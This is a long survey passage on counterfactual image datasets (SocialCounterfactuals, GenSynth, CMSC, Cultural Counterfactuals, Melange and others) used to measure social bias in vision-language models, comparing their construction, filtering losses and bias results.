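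The independence assumption is probably wrong, because images in a set have the same occupation, starting noise and layout, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, if half the candidate sets were flawless and the other half contained only bad images, half the sets would survive regardless of their size. The formula therefore probably underestimates how many large sets survive.

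Filtering removed every set for 102 of the 260 occupations, in all three parts of the dataset, leaving 158. This is good evidence that some sets were much easier to make than others. In the race and gender part, each occupation had 400 candidate sets, of which an average of about 30 passed all three filters. If every occupation had been equally easy, the chance of even one losing all 400 would have been negligible.

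Some of these losses probably came from stereotypes in the image generator. In a sample that Howard and colleagues inspected, the generator failed to produce men for "midwife" and "maid", whatever race the caption named. Neither job is among the 158 remaining occupations. VisoGender lost occupations when photographs of one gender were scarce, and generated datasets seem to have a similar weakness, although the remaining occupations include nurse and construction worker.

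Adding an attribute therefore requires even more generated images than the increase in cells suggests. Doubling the number of occupations would double the number of images needed, if the new occupations were equally easy to draw. Crossing race and gender with two age groups would also double the number of cells, but each set would grow from 12 images to 24. With p at 0.84, the share of surviving sets would fall from 12.6% to 1.6%, and each surviving set would require about 16 times as many generated images. Howard and colleagues also ran a three-attribute trial with sets of 60. The survival rate of the sets of 30 implies that about nine of 104,000 such candidates would survive. They ended up with 266 sets, but don't report how many candidates they started with.

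One way to lose fewer sets is to match fewer people at a time, as in CMSC, where only race varies within a matched group. If p were 0.84 there too, about 30% of its groups of seven would survive, compared with 0.8% of sets that covered all 28 combinations of race, gender and age. The drawback is that CMSC's pictures don't match across gender or age.

### Editing photographs of real scenes

Another way is to regenerate only the images that fail. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha et al., 2023) did roughly this with photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes. The aim was to keep real backgrounds but break the connection between the background and the person's gender.

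The gender of the people pictured was correlated with the rest of the image. Men were overrepresented in sports scenes and women in kitchens. Smith and colleagues blacked out the people and trained a classifier on the rest of each image. Given one picture of a man and one of a woman, the classifier correctly identified which was which about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also tested a simple search method that ranks captions by the words they contain, after replacing all gendered words with neutral ones. This method can't be biased about gender in any ordinary sense, yet its MaxSkew for the top 25 results was 0.29, almost the same as CLIP's 0.28. A random ranking scored 0.15. A tester who used these photographs without knowing this could easily conclude that a model favors men when it actually favors certain scenes.

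To make the matched images, Smith and colleagues selected 11,541 photographs that showed one person whose gender was clear from the captions. They cut out the part with the person, edited it using instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman", and put it back. The editor was InstructPix2Pix, which Brooks and colleagues had trained on Prompt-to-Prompt pairs. Editing the whole photograph gave worse results.

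They made 16 edits of each photograph, then used CLIP again to compare each edit with the most similar pictures in the collection. An edit passed if enough of these neighbours were real photographs and enough showed the intended gender. A photograph stayed in the dataset if at least one male and one female edit passed. This left 3,973 photographs, or 34%, and produced a dataset of 7,946 images called GenSynth.

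Allowing several attempts at each image greatly increases the share of photographs that can be kept. If eight of the 16 edits were for each gender and their results were independent, a pass rate of only about one edit in ten would explain the 34%. With a single attempt for each gender, the same pass rate would have left about 1% of the photographs. Prompt-to-Prompt sets are harder to repair this way when the whole set comes from one batch, but an editor can work on one person at a time.

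CLIP's MaxSkew for the top 25 results was 0.23 on GenSynth, compared with 0.27 on the original versions of the same photographs. Smith and colleagues conclude that measured gender bias is largely due to backgrounds and other associations. "Largely" seems too strong, though the confound is substantial. A random ranking of a balanced collection scores about 0.14, so the edits removed roughly a third of CLIP's excess over chance.

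GenSynth varies only gender, and it uses the activities that appear in COCO instead of a list of social concepts. The filter is also more likely to keep simple scenes.

### Painting new people into a scene

Prompt-to-Prompt keeps the images in a set similar, but it generates each one from scratch. Inpainting gives tighter control because the model fills in only the part of a picture that the researcher masks, so everything outside the mask should stay the same.

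In *They're All Doctors*, Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied inpainting to generated scenes of about 270 professions. A language model wrote some 8,300 captions, such as "An architect reviewing blueprints in a bright office", and an image generator made three pictures for each. Another program then masked the visible parts of the body, including the face, hair, arms and legs, and the inpainting model filled them in four times, with a different person each time. Abdel Magid and colleagues made about 100,000 images this way, and a similar number for subjects other than professions.

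With around 31 captions for each profession, the scenes are probably more varied than those in SocialCounterfactuals, where the four prefixes add almost nothing to the description. The people vary in nationality, age, gender, skin colour, body type and hair, but each scene shows only a sample of the possible combinations. This keeps the sets small and suits the dataset's purpose of training CLIP to ignore appearance. Sampling is less convenient for measuring intersectional bias, because a scene with a young Nigerian woman may have no matching picture of a young Nigerian man.

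Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024), in *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, masked even less of the picture. They took photographs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions, and repainted only visible skin, once as a man and once as a woman, leaving clothes, hair and background unchanged. They found people in 606,041 photographs and produced 1,212,082 images, about seven times as many as SocialCounterfactuals.

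The dataset contains exactly two images per photograph, so Sirotkin and colleagues apparently didn't filter out bad results. They report that the method sometimes distorts the faces of people who are lying down and occasionally adds a digital camera for no clear reason. It also gives everyone in a group photograph the same gender. Like GenSynth, the dataset varies only gender and takes its concepts from whatever the photographs show.

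Sirotkin and colleagues compared their images with SocialCounterfactuals by asking a version of CLIP to identify people's gender:

| Images | Men identified correctly | Women identified correctly | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.4% | 92.8% | 14.4 |
| Pinpoint Counterfactuals | 92.3% | 97.2% | 5.0 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

They argue that SocialCounterfactuals makes the model look much less biased than it is, and that their own images give a more realistic result. The first point seems right for this test, but the filters are a likely cause. Howard and colleagues discarded every set that varied gender if CLIP got even one person's gender wrong, so another version of CLIP will naturally do well on the remaining images. A test that doesn't depend on recognising gender might be much less affected. The comparison shows the danger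 of filtering a dataset with a model closely related to the one being tested, but not that Prompt-to-Prompt itself hides bias. The same caution applies to GenSynth, because Smith and colleagues also filtered with CLIP before testing CLIP models.

### Many questions, fewer pictures

*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 34,581 pairs of questions about 177 occupations, but these use only 5,924 pairs of images, or 11,848 images in total.

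Xiao and colleagues started with 248 occupations from US labour statistics and generated 100 pictures for each combination of occupation and gender. They then used InstructPix2Pix to change the person's gender in every picture. Each original and its edited version passed as a pair if neither had explicit content, each showed exactly one person, and CLIP recognised the intended gender in both. They kept up to 20 passing pairs for each combination.

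The number of occupations fell from 248 to 177 because some had no suitable partner, which is a different reason than in SocialCounterfactuals. In each question, a model chooses between two occupations, such as chief executive and executive secretary. Xiao and colleagues wanted the two jobs to look and sound alike, but one had to employ mostly men and the other mostly women. The remaining 177 occupations form 486 pairs. Since one occupation can have up to ten partners, each pair of images appears in almost six questions on average.

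GenderBias-VL has more occupations than SocialCounterfactuals, but it has only one attribute and about 33 images for each occupation and gender. Of the five datasets below, only SocialCounterfactuals shows every combination of two attributes in the same scene.

| Makers | Original scene | Attributes varied | Images per scene | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | Generated | Two of race, gender and physical characteristics | 10, 12 or 30 | 170,832 |
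| Smith and colleagues | Photograph | Gender | 2 | 7,946 |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Generated | Several, sampled | 4 | About 100,000, professions only |
| Sirotkin and colleagues | Photograph | Gender | 2 | 1,212,082 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Generated | Gender | 2 | 11,848 |

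## Why occupation dominates and how newer datasets go beyond it

Most of the datasets discussed so far, including SocialCounterfactuals, GenderBias-VL and VisoGender, test stereotypes about jobs. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Sathe, Jain and Sitaram, 2024) also covers gender, race and age bias only in connection with professions. Other stereotypes may do just as much harm, but occupations are much easier to work with.

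### Why researchers choose occupations

Occupation dominates mainly because a picture can show a job, while a trait such as honesty would be hard to show. A chef stands at a stove in a white jacket, and a construction worker wears a hard hat. Sathe and colleagues generated pictures that deliberately conceal the worker's gender, race and age. They describe each profession through an action, so a viewer should still be able to recognise the job.

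Some jobs are also hard to show in an image. Economists and brokers look alike in SocialCounterfactuals, and Howard and colleagues had the same problem with special education teachers and primary school teachers. Their images of pensioners usually show an elderly person, which isn't enough to identify the person as a pensioner.

Researchers can also reuse existing lists of occupations, which saves work and makes new results easier to compare with old ones. VisoGender uses the Winogender list. Howard and colleagues combined four others: one from StereoSet, which tests language models, and three from research on models that handle images.

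I would not put too much weight on this reason, though.

 

Naik and Nushi, who supplied one of the four lists, also had a list of 63 personality traits. Howard and colleagues tried that list too, but ended up with pictures of occupations only.

The availability of labour statistics is a third reason to use occupations. Official figures show how many nurses are women, so a researcher can check whether a model exaggerates a real imbalance or reproduces it. This check isn't possible for a trait like belligerence, which has no official figures by race. Xiao and colleagues used labour statistics to choose which occupations to include, and Hall and colleagues compared them with models' errors.

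A bias score doesn't strictly need these figures, because skew on a matched dataset compares a group's share with an equal share. A model's bias can also be compared with human stereotypes. Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022), in *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, did this for gender bias on everyday activities and found that the two mostly agreed.

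### The traits and religions that Howard and colleagues discarded

The best evidence that visibility matters most comes from the pictures that Howard and colleagues left out of SocialCounterfactuals. They put each of the 63 personality traits into captions such as "A helpful white man" and "A helpful black woman", much as they had done with occupations. They found that their image generator, Stable Diffusion, struggled to depict the traits, and that including them made the people's race and gender less clear, so they dropped personality from the dataset.

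They report no error rates, so it is hard to say whether all 63 traits failed equally badly. The captions may also have contributed to the failures. "Helpful" doesn't specify what the person should be doing, while "chef" implies a kitchen and a uniform. A caption about someone carrying an old man's shopping might have worked better.

Religion failed in a different way when Howard and colleagues tried Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and agnostic as attributes. The pictures of Christians, atheists and agnostics were nearly identical. Where pictures did differ, the generator mostly distinguished the religions by race.

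The identical pictures are arguably correct, since atheists don't look different from agnostics, and a better image generator would not change that. Using race to depict religion is worse for a bias test, because if the Hindu in a set looks Indian and the Christian looks White, a tester can't tell whether the model's output depends on religion or race. Adding a visible sign of religion could separate the two, but it would create the same problem as the headscarves and mosques in MMBias.

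### CMSC and the problem of the smile

Cheng and colleagues dealt with the vagueness of traits by spelling them out. Their 18 concepts, which they drew from sociological research, fall into three groups:

| Group | Concepts in CMSC |
|---|---|
| Personality | Compassionate, belligerent, authority, pleasant, unpleasant |
| Responsibility | Tool user, weapon user, career, family, chef working, earning money |
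| Education | Middle school, high school, university, good student, bad student, science, arts |

The prompt for "pleasant" describes a person with a friendly smile and a relaxed posture in a sunny park. The "unpleasant" person scowls with crossed arms in a dimly lit room, and the "belligerent" person stands in an alley with clenched fists.

For each concept, Cheng and colleagues wrote prompts for all 28 combinations of race, gender and age, varying the wording with synonyms. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of the generator used for SocialCounterfactuals, and used Prompt-to-Prompt to match the images across races.

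Each prompt produced 100 images, which gives 28 × 100 × 18 = 50,400 images, consistent with the reported starting size of over 50,000 for the test set. After filtering, 12,019 remained, or about 24%. CLIP was used to remove images that didn't match their prompts, and three experts voted on quality and explicit content. If the images for one attribute were poor, the whole set was discarded.

The 24% reflects balancing as well as image quality, because Cheng and colleagues also removed good images of concepts and groups that the generator drew easily. As with photographs, the hardest combinations therefore limited the number of images kept for the others. CMSC still kept a much larger share than the 3% in SocialCounterfactuals. CMSC's smaller matched groups, newer generator and more detailed prompts may all have helped.

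CMSC mainly widens concepts, since its race, gender and age labels are much like FairFace's.

It is less clear that CMSC tests a model on personality. Cheng and colleagues show the model a picture and ask it to choose from a list that includes "pleasant" and "unpleasant". The right answer is visible in the person's face and often in the lighting. A model that reads smiles correctly for every race will have a skew of zero, even if it would assume that a Black man with a neutral expression is unpleasant.

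The test can still show whether a model labels the same expression differently on different people. Suppose there are 100 belligerent pictures for each of the seven races. A model labels all 100 Black people belligerent but only 80 people of each other race, and uses the label for no other pictures. Black people then make up 100 of the 580 labelled pictures, or 17.2%, compared with a fair share of 14.3%. The skew is ln(17.2/14.3), or about 0.19. This would be a real bias in how the model labels clenched fists, but a test with neutral faces might give a very different result.

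The question's wording is another problem. It begins "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face", which more or less tells the model to use the attributes it should ignore, so a model that follows instructions well could score worse than one that doesn't.

Among the education concepts, the prompt for a young person in middle school describes a 14-year-old in a classroom, while the prompt for an old person describes someone in their sixties with worn-out clothes and calloused hands, whose schooling ended at middle school. A tester who compares young and old people on this concept is therefore comparing a pupil with a manual worker. The "good student" wears glasses, so a model could recognise good students by their glasses.

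At least one published score is also hard to explain. Cheng and colleagues report a skew of 1.6 for old people and "belligerent" in LLaVA-13B, an open chat model. Old people make up about half of the balanced test set, so even if everyone the model called belligerent were old, their share would be only twice the fair share, and the skew could not exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Either the calculation differs from the published formula or the images behind this score were far from balanced.

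### Activities as a middle course

Activities are easier to see than traits and cover more of life than jobs. The VL-Bias dataset of Zhang and colleagues includes 52 activities, such as shopping, and 13 occupations. It contains about 24,000 image-caption pairs, with photographs from the web and existing collections such as COCO. Its concepts extend beyond occupation, but gender is its only demographic attribute.

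Each occupation has roughly 850 image pairs (about 11,000 across 13 occupations), while each activity has 250 (13,000 in total). Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but photographs of clearly recognisable jobs may have been easier to find.

They had no matching photographs of men and women, so the surroundings differed from picture to picture. As a result, when the pictures showed people shopping, the probability that a model assigned to "shopping" varied more among pictures of the same gender than between the genders. Editing the pictures with the image generators of the time might have changed the backgrounds as well as the person's gender.

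Their solution was to change the pixels by a small, limited amount, chosen by working backwards through the model, until the model classified a woman as a man. They also swapped the gendered word in the caption. The model then had to fill in a blank at the end of a caption such as "The man is". They calculated bias as

bias = (P′(concept) − P(concept)) / (P′(gender) − P(gender))

where P is the model's probability for the original picture and P′ is its probability after the change. "Gender" here means the original gender. Suppose that the change lowers the probability of "woman" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability of "shopping" from 0.6 to 0.4. The bias is −0.2/−0.8 = 0.25, and the positive sign means that the model links shopping with women. Dividing by the change in gender corrects for pictures in which the switch was only partly successful.

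This makes it easy to add concepts, because each photograph is altered to produce its own counterpart and testers don't have to find photographs of male midwives, for example. But the altered picture probably still looks like a woman to a human viewer, so a person can't check the match by eye. The changes are also specific to one model, so testers can't share one set of altered images. Making the changes requires access to the model's internal workings, so the method can't be used on a model available only through a company's website.

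*VIGNETTE* (2025) is broader. Its synthetic images combine 75 activities with eight kinds of attribute: ability, age, gender, nationality, physical traits, race, religion and socioeconomic status. It starts from a classification of activities that Ås published in 1978, but keeps only actions that a viewer can see, which excludes daydreaming and remembering, for instance.

VIGNETTE covers more demographic attributes and social concepts than earlier datasets, though the need to show a concept in an image still limits which ones it can include. Some of its comparisons change two things at once, such as one between a woman cooking and a man programming. If a model favors the programmer, a tester needs further comparisons to tell whether gender or activity was responsible.

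### Changing the place instead of the person

Cultural Counterfactuals, which Howard, Su and Fraser released in March 2026, avoids confounding religion with race by showing the same person in different places. The same young woman might appear near a church in one picture and near a mosque in another. Her race is the same in both, so it can't explain a difference in the model's answers.

Thoughtworks' *Cultural counterfactuals*, a summary of the project, gives the following totals:

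| Attribute | Settings | Sets | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | 8 | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 2,499 | 7,497 |
| Total | 17 | 10,331 | 59,827 |

In every row, the number of images equals the number of sets times the number of settings, so each set is complete. The religious settings are Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Shinto, Hindu and Buddhist. The countries are France, Germany, Morocco, South Africa, Brazil, the United States, China and India. The socioeconomic settings show low, middle and high incomes.

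The team generated 7,200 pictures of people from 144 descriptions that combined race, age and gender. They selected photographs of places without people from three existing datasets with human labels, and used an image editor to add the synthetic people. If the sets are spread evenly over the descriptions, there are about 36 images for each combination of description and religion, but only about 17 for each combination of description and income level.

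Income was the hardest attribute to show. The team checked the source photographs and rejected 69.4% of those for socioeconomic status. Houses and their interiors vary widely within one income level, and a picture of an ordinary flat may not show whether the residents have a low or middle income.

The finished images had to pass two more checks. First, each image needed a CLIP similarity of at least 0.85 to the original person and 0.75 to the original place. Then another program removed the person, and a vision-language model had to identify the setting from what was left. Removing the person was sensible because the model might otherwise have guessed the religion from the person's race.

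When an image failed, the team regenerated it instead of discarding the set. They tried up to 25 times with the original photograph where the blending had failed, then ran up to four more rounds with new photographs of the same kind of place. Thoughtworks reports that this saved over 98% of the data.

Regenerating failed images offsets much of the disadvantage of large sets, although it takes more computing time on the difficult images. If each image had an 84% chance of success, as in the earlier estimate for SocialCounterfactuals, only 35% of sets of six would be complete after one attempt per image (0.84⁶). A second attempt at each failed image would raise the success rate to 97.4% per image and 86% per set.

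Cultural Counterfactuals widens the range of attributes. Its social concepts come from the questions, which ask, for example, for a recommended salary or rent, or a description of the person. The team collected more than nine million responses from five open models. The setting affected the recommended salaries and rents, but the direction of the effect varied by model. Toxic responses were concentrated on particular religions and on low-income settings.

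Models recognised religion and nationality more reliably than income, so a model may look unbiased on income because it doesn't distinguish poor neighbourhoods from rich ones. Refusals can also make a model look unbiased, since a model that refuses to answer produces little toxic text. Thoughtworks found that some backgrounds made models refuse much more often.

Thoughtworks argues that if a model suggests a lower salary for a woman near a mosque than for the same woman near a church, the mosque must be the sole cause. A single pair can't show this, because the two photographs may also differ in weather, the condition of the buildings or the apparent wealth of the area. Averaging over many sets reduces the effect of accidental differences, but not of consistent ones, such as mosques appearing mostly in poorer streets. Standing near a mosque also doesn't make someone Muslim, so the test measures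 bias about places as well as about people.

The summary also overstates the dataset's novelty by describing it as the first for diagnosing bias about religion, nationality and socioeconomic status. MMBias covered religion and nationality in 2023, and VIGNETTE covered all three in 2025. The dataset is new in that it keeps the person constant.

### Putting the concept in the question

MMBias already put its concepts in words instead of pictures. In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) did the same on a large scale by turning BBQ, a text-only bias test by Parrish and colleagues, into pictures. A typical BBQ item says that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and asks who the secretary was. The text doesn't answer the question, so the correct response is "unknown".

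BBQ covers nine kinds of attribute, and Rezaei and colleagues kept seven: age, gender, appearance, socioeconomic status, race, religion and disability. They dropped nationality and sexual orientation because these attributes often lack distinct visual cues. For the same reason, they left out mental conditions and comparisons between transgender and cisgender people.

Whether an attribute is visible evidently depends on the dataset's design. Cultural Counterfactuals shows nationality through the background, but Rezaei and colleagues put both people in the same scene, so the background can't distinguish their nationalities.

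They generated each scene and each character separately. For every character, they made 50 candidate pictures and kept those that passed automatic checks, rewriting the prompt if fewer than 25 remained. A vision-language model labelled each character's age, gender and race, and human annotators checked the results. The two characters in a picture had to match on all three labels, except for the attribute being tested. For example, a rich person and a poor person should have the same race, gender and age group.

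Each of the 12,640 scenarios has ten composed pictures, for a total of 126,400. This is more than twice the size of CMSC, but there is less independent evidence than the total implies, because every context appears four times to reverse the order of the characters and to ask both a negative and a positive question. There are 3,160 distinct contexts.

The composed images also reuse the same original pictures. With 25 pictures of each of two characters and 25 of a scene, a researcher could compose 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 images from 75 originals, before matching the characters. Rezaei and colleagues point out that they could have released many more compositions. But if the image generator gave most of its wheelchair users sad expressions, composing more images would repeat those expressions, not average them out. The number of original pictures therefore matters more than the number of compositions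 when estimating how reliable a bias score is.

Rezaei and colleagues tested 23 open models on the original text and on the pictures, measuring fairness as the share of answers that choose "unknown". Every model scored lower with pictures than with text, and the average fell by 0.291, from about 0.79 to 0.50. The smallest drop was 0.098, in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the largest was 0.525, in InternVL3.5-38B. Larger models did better within some model families but not in others.

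Seven of the models correctly identified which person had the attribute in question more than 90% of the time when Rezaei and colleagues asked them, so poor visual recognition doesn't explain the drop. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 93% of the time but almost never answered "unknown" to the bias questions. Missing context explains only a little of the drop, since adding a neutral description of the scene raised the average score by 0.047.

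Calling the whole drop a loss of fairness is more debatable, because a model that guessed at random would score zero without favouring any group. Rezaei and colleagues therefore also measured how often a guess matched the stereotype. Models guessed more often with pictures than with text, but a smaller share of their guesses was stereotypical (73% on average, compared with 85% with text).

As a rough estimate from the averages, the models guessed on about 21 of every 100 questions with text, following the stereotype in 18 and going against it in three. With pictures, they guessed on about 50, following the stereotype in 36 and going against it in 14. Stereotypical guesses therefore outnumbered the others by about 22 with pictures, up from 15 with text. This increase is much smaller than the drop of 29 in "unknown" answers. The estimate assumes that the scenarios with stereotype labels are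 typical. Socioeconomic status has no such labels, and only 27% of the race scenarios have them.

Religion was also a problem here. Models identified the intended religion 85% of the time, although nobody can reliably tell what a person believes by looking at them. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the image generator had added signs of religion, such as clothing or headwear, so these scenarios partly test how models respond to those signs.

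Melange uses its pictures to cover more attributes and its text to cover more concepts, so its questions can be about secretaries, drug buyers and science professors without pictures of any of them. This also avoids CMSC's problem with the smile, because the pictures are not meant to contain the answers.

### How the broader datasets compare

Two other datasets are similar to Melange. SB-Bench (Narnaware et al., 2025) also turns BBQ scenarios into pictures. Rezaei and colleagues criticise it because the two people may differ in more than the attribute under test, and because it gives the characters written names, so a model might react to a name instead of a face. The criticism comes from the makers of a competing dataset, but both problems would be confounds.

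*VLBiasBench* (2024) uses synthetic images from several generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1. It has multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and the open-ended ones cover race, gender, religion and profession. Using several generators is a useful precaution because a bias that appears with only one may come from how that generator depicts people.

| Dataset | Attributes varied | Concepts | What it mainly widens |
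|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Bias | Gender | 52 activities and 13 occupations, in photographs | Concepts |
| CMSC | Race, gender and age | 18, in generated images | Concepts |
| VIGNETTE | Eight kinds | 75 activities, in generated images | Both |
| Cultural Counterfactuals | Religion, nationality and socioeconomic status | In the questions | Attributes |
| Melange | Seven kinds | In the questions, from BBQ | Attributes in images, concepts in text |
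| SB-Bench | Kinds taken from BBQ | In the questions, from BBQ | Attributes in images, concepts in text |
| VLBiasBench | Several, including race, gender and religion | Professions in images, others in text | Mainly attributes |

*VLBiasBench* shows why this breadth is useful in practice. It ranked models by how much the sentiment of their open-ended answers differed between groups, with the most biased model first. Phi-3-vision, a small model from Microsoft, ranked first for religion and second for profession, but 14th for race and 22nd for gender. Testing only for gender would have made it look like one of the less biased models.

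## Asking many questions about the same images

A tester can show a chat model a photograph of a woman waiting for a train and ask what she earns, where she lives and whether she went to university, then ask the same questions about a matching picture of a man. The pictures don't show the answers, but they only have to show the person because the questions supply the social concepts. MMBias and Melange also put their concepts in words, but each question in Melange belongs to a particular scene. If the same images can be used for every question, adding a concept takes more prompts but no new pictures.

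### Counting images and answers separately

Moving the concept into the question removes the number of concepts from the formula for a dataset's size:

images = attribute combinations × repetitions

answers = images × questions × runs

A run is one pass through the questions. Testers often make several, because a chat model can answer the same question differently each time.

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tests 22 open chat models on 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations, all with the same 5,000 photographs. Each of the 81 concepts is therefore tested on about 2,500 photographs of each gender. A dataset that depicted each concept in 5,000 separate images would need 405,000 images, more than twice as many as SocialCounterfactuals has.

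Traits are also no harder to test than jobs. The model sees an ordinary photograph and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether the person is, for example, stubborn. As in Melange, the picture doesn't contain the answer. Every model's answers differed significantly between men and women on more than 65% of the traits, and the models attributed negative traits such as "moody" and "arrogant" more often to men. With this many photographs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the percentage is a poor measure of how large the differences are.

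Existing datasets get more images per cell in the same way. FOCUS has only eight images per cell when each occupation counts as a concept, but a question about income can use all 48 images of each race and gender group. In the race and gender part of SocialCounterfactuals, the number of images per cell rises from about 50 to 7,936 for such a question.

Asking more questions about the same images requires more prompts but no new images. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 either/or questions about each of 15,726 generated images based on 500 faces. Each question was asked three times in each of four orderings, which came to 300 prompts per image, or about 4.7 million answers from each model. That is feasible with open models on a researcher's own computers, but expensive with a commercial model that charges for every answer.

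Asking more questions also can't make up for having too few images. If the women in a set of images happen to be better dressed than the men, the clothes may affect the answers to all 81 questions.

Chat models suit this approach better than CLIP does. CLIP only scores how well an image matches a text, so it can't suggest a salary based on a candidate's biography. It also can't indicate that a picture doesn't answer the question, so a search for "a wealthy person" always ranks someone first, even if none of the pictures shows whether the person is wealthy.

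### Five questions about status

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced PAIRS, a set of 200 generated images. It has 50 scenes, each in four versions that show a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. In 20 scenes the person's job is unclear, such as someone in scrubs in a hospital. Another 20 show everyday activities like cooking, and 10 could be either innocent or criminal, such as someone standing outside a window.

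Fraser and Kiritchenko tested four open chat models and asked every question three times. For the first 20 scenes, they matched the question to the picture, asking, for example, whether the person in scrubs was a doctor or a nurse. All four models chose the male-dominated job significantly more often for men than for women.

For the everyday scenes, they asked the same five questions about every picture: whether the person was high-status or low-status, a college graduate or a high school dropout, wealthy or poor, the boss or the employee, and from the suburbs or the inner city. The 80 images provided 20 per group for each question. Using separate images for each of the five concepts would have required 400 images to keep 20 per group.

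The models' answers depended heavily on the aspect of status in question. All four models were more likely to place White people in the suburbs, and three were more likely to call them wealthy. The differences were small and mixed for education and for whether someone was a boss or an employee, so a tester who asked only about those would have found little racial bias. With the five questions combined, three models favoured White people, two of them significantly.

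For the ten ambiguous scenes, the results depended even more on the question. When the models had to choose between a criminal and an innocent explanation, their answers for Black and White people didn't differ significantly. This is weak evidence of fairness, because there were only 20 images for each race. Fraser and Kiritchenko then gave the models open-ended prompts about the same images, such as requests for a description or a story, and found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten scenes.

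In one of those scenes, the person wears an orange prison jumpsuit. All four models used words related to crime or prison for the Black man, and none did for the White woman. Three also used such words for the White man, so race can't be the whole explanation. A few examples showed the opposite pattern, such as one model describing only the White man in a ski mask as a criminal.

Other researchers can reuse the questions along with the images. *LVLM-Compress-Bench* (2025) applies both to models that have been compressed to run on less hardware.

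### Fifty-seven million answers

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, did something similar with SocialCounterfactuals. Their five main prompts asked a model to describe the image, write a backstory for the person, pretend to be the person, or give five keywords for the person's characteristics or personality. They put these to five open models in three runs:

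170,832 images × 5 prompts × 5 models × 3 runs = 12,812,400 answers

More prompts, numerical ratings and a check on PATA's photographs brought the total to 57 million answers. About 24 million came from repeating prompts with an added instruction not to stereotype. Howard and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, but on a small sample because of the cost.

They used an automatic tool called Perspective to score each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1. Their main measure, *MaxToxicity*, is the highest score in a counterfactual set minus the lowest. The table gives the 90th percentile of *MaxToxicity* for the images that vary physical characteristics and gender, so about a tenth of these sets had a gap at least that large.

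| Prompt | BakLLaVA | LLaVA-13b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the image | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Write a backstory | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Pretend to be the person | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Keywords for characteristics | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Keywords for personality | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The three models look almost equally good when they describe the image. BakLLaVA and LLaVA-13b also score about the same on characteristics, but BakLLaVA's gap is three times as large on personality. The images are the same throughout, so the models' ranking depends a lot on the prompt.

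Some of each gap is due to chance, because MaxToxicity compares the two most extreme answers in a set. Larger sets are more likely to contain an extreme answer, so scores for sets of 30 and sets of 10 aren't directly comparable.

Looking at which groups receive the most toxic answers is more informative. Among the race and gender sets with the largest gaps, a picture of a Black person produced the highest toxicity score 40% to 50% of the time. Black men and women are two of the 12 groups, so the rate expected by chance is 17%. In the sets that vary physical characteristics and gender, pictures of obese people produced the highest score 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

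Perspective may somewhat exaggerate the figure for Black people. It agreed less with human annotators on answers that mentioned a Black person, partly because it flagged harmless answers, such as a description of a Black police officer with a gun.

Howard and colleagues also counted words associated with competence, using a list from social psychology. Pictures of obese and old people produced the fewest of these words in every model. But when they asked the models to rate job performance and similar qualities from 1 to 10, most groups scored about the same. Obese people were again the main exception.

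Asking a model only one question can be misleading. BakLLaVA's numerical ratings were among the highest for Black people and lowest for White people, but pictures of Black people were the most likely to trigger its most toxic text. A tester who saw only the ratings would conclude that the model favours Black people.

Kolli and colleagues tested six open models and also found that the results depended on the question. When they changed one feature of a person's appearance, such as clothing or hair, the share of favourable answers rose by an average of 24 percentage points for "stylish" and 11 for "wealthy", but hardly changed for "honest" or "loyal". Age and body type affected the answers about twice as much as ethnicity and gender did. This fits the results for obese and old people, and suggests that a test with many questions can still miss the largest biases if its images vary only race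 and gender.

### Three ways to ask about income

REFLECT, the set of tests Chen and colleagues built on FOCUS, varies both the form and the subject of the questions. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2, but report forced-choice results for only the first four.

The forced-choice task gives a model two versions of the same photograph with different faces. The model must choose which person probably earns more, which is better educated, or which it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Ten faces make 45 pairs, so the 48 original photographs give 2,160 pairs for each question. Chen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and kept a result only if the model chose the same face each time.

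The models tended to favour men on income and women on safety. White men often won the income comparisons, and Black women often lost to almost every other group. A test that used only one of these questions would suggest a general preference for men or for women, depending on the question.

In Gemini's answers about income, one group beat the other more than 90% of the time in 79% of the 45 pairings of race and gender groups. The figure was 71% for GPT-5, but only 7% when the question was about safety.

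A forced choice can make a small preference look large. If a model always estimates one person's income at $101,000 and the other's at $100,000, it will choose the first person every time when asked who earns more, even though its estimates differ by only 1%.

The other two tasks give a better idea of the size. In the multiple-choice task, a model is given one picture and chooses from six salary brackets or four levels of education. In the salary task, the model is also given a short biography and must give an exact salary. Combining 480 images with 50 biographies per occupation gives 24,000 cases.

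GPT-5's results show how much the format matters:

| Task | Income or salary | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Favours men | Tends to favour men |
| Multiple choice | Favours men | Favours women |
| Salary with a biography | No clear effect of gender or race | Not asked |

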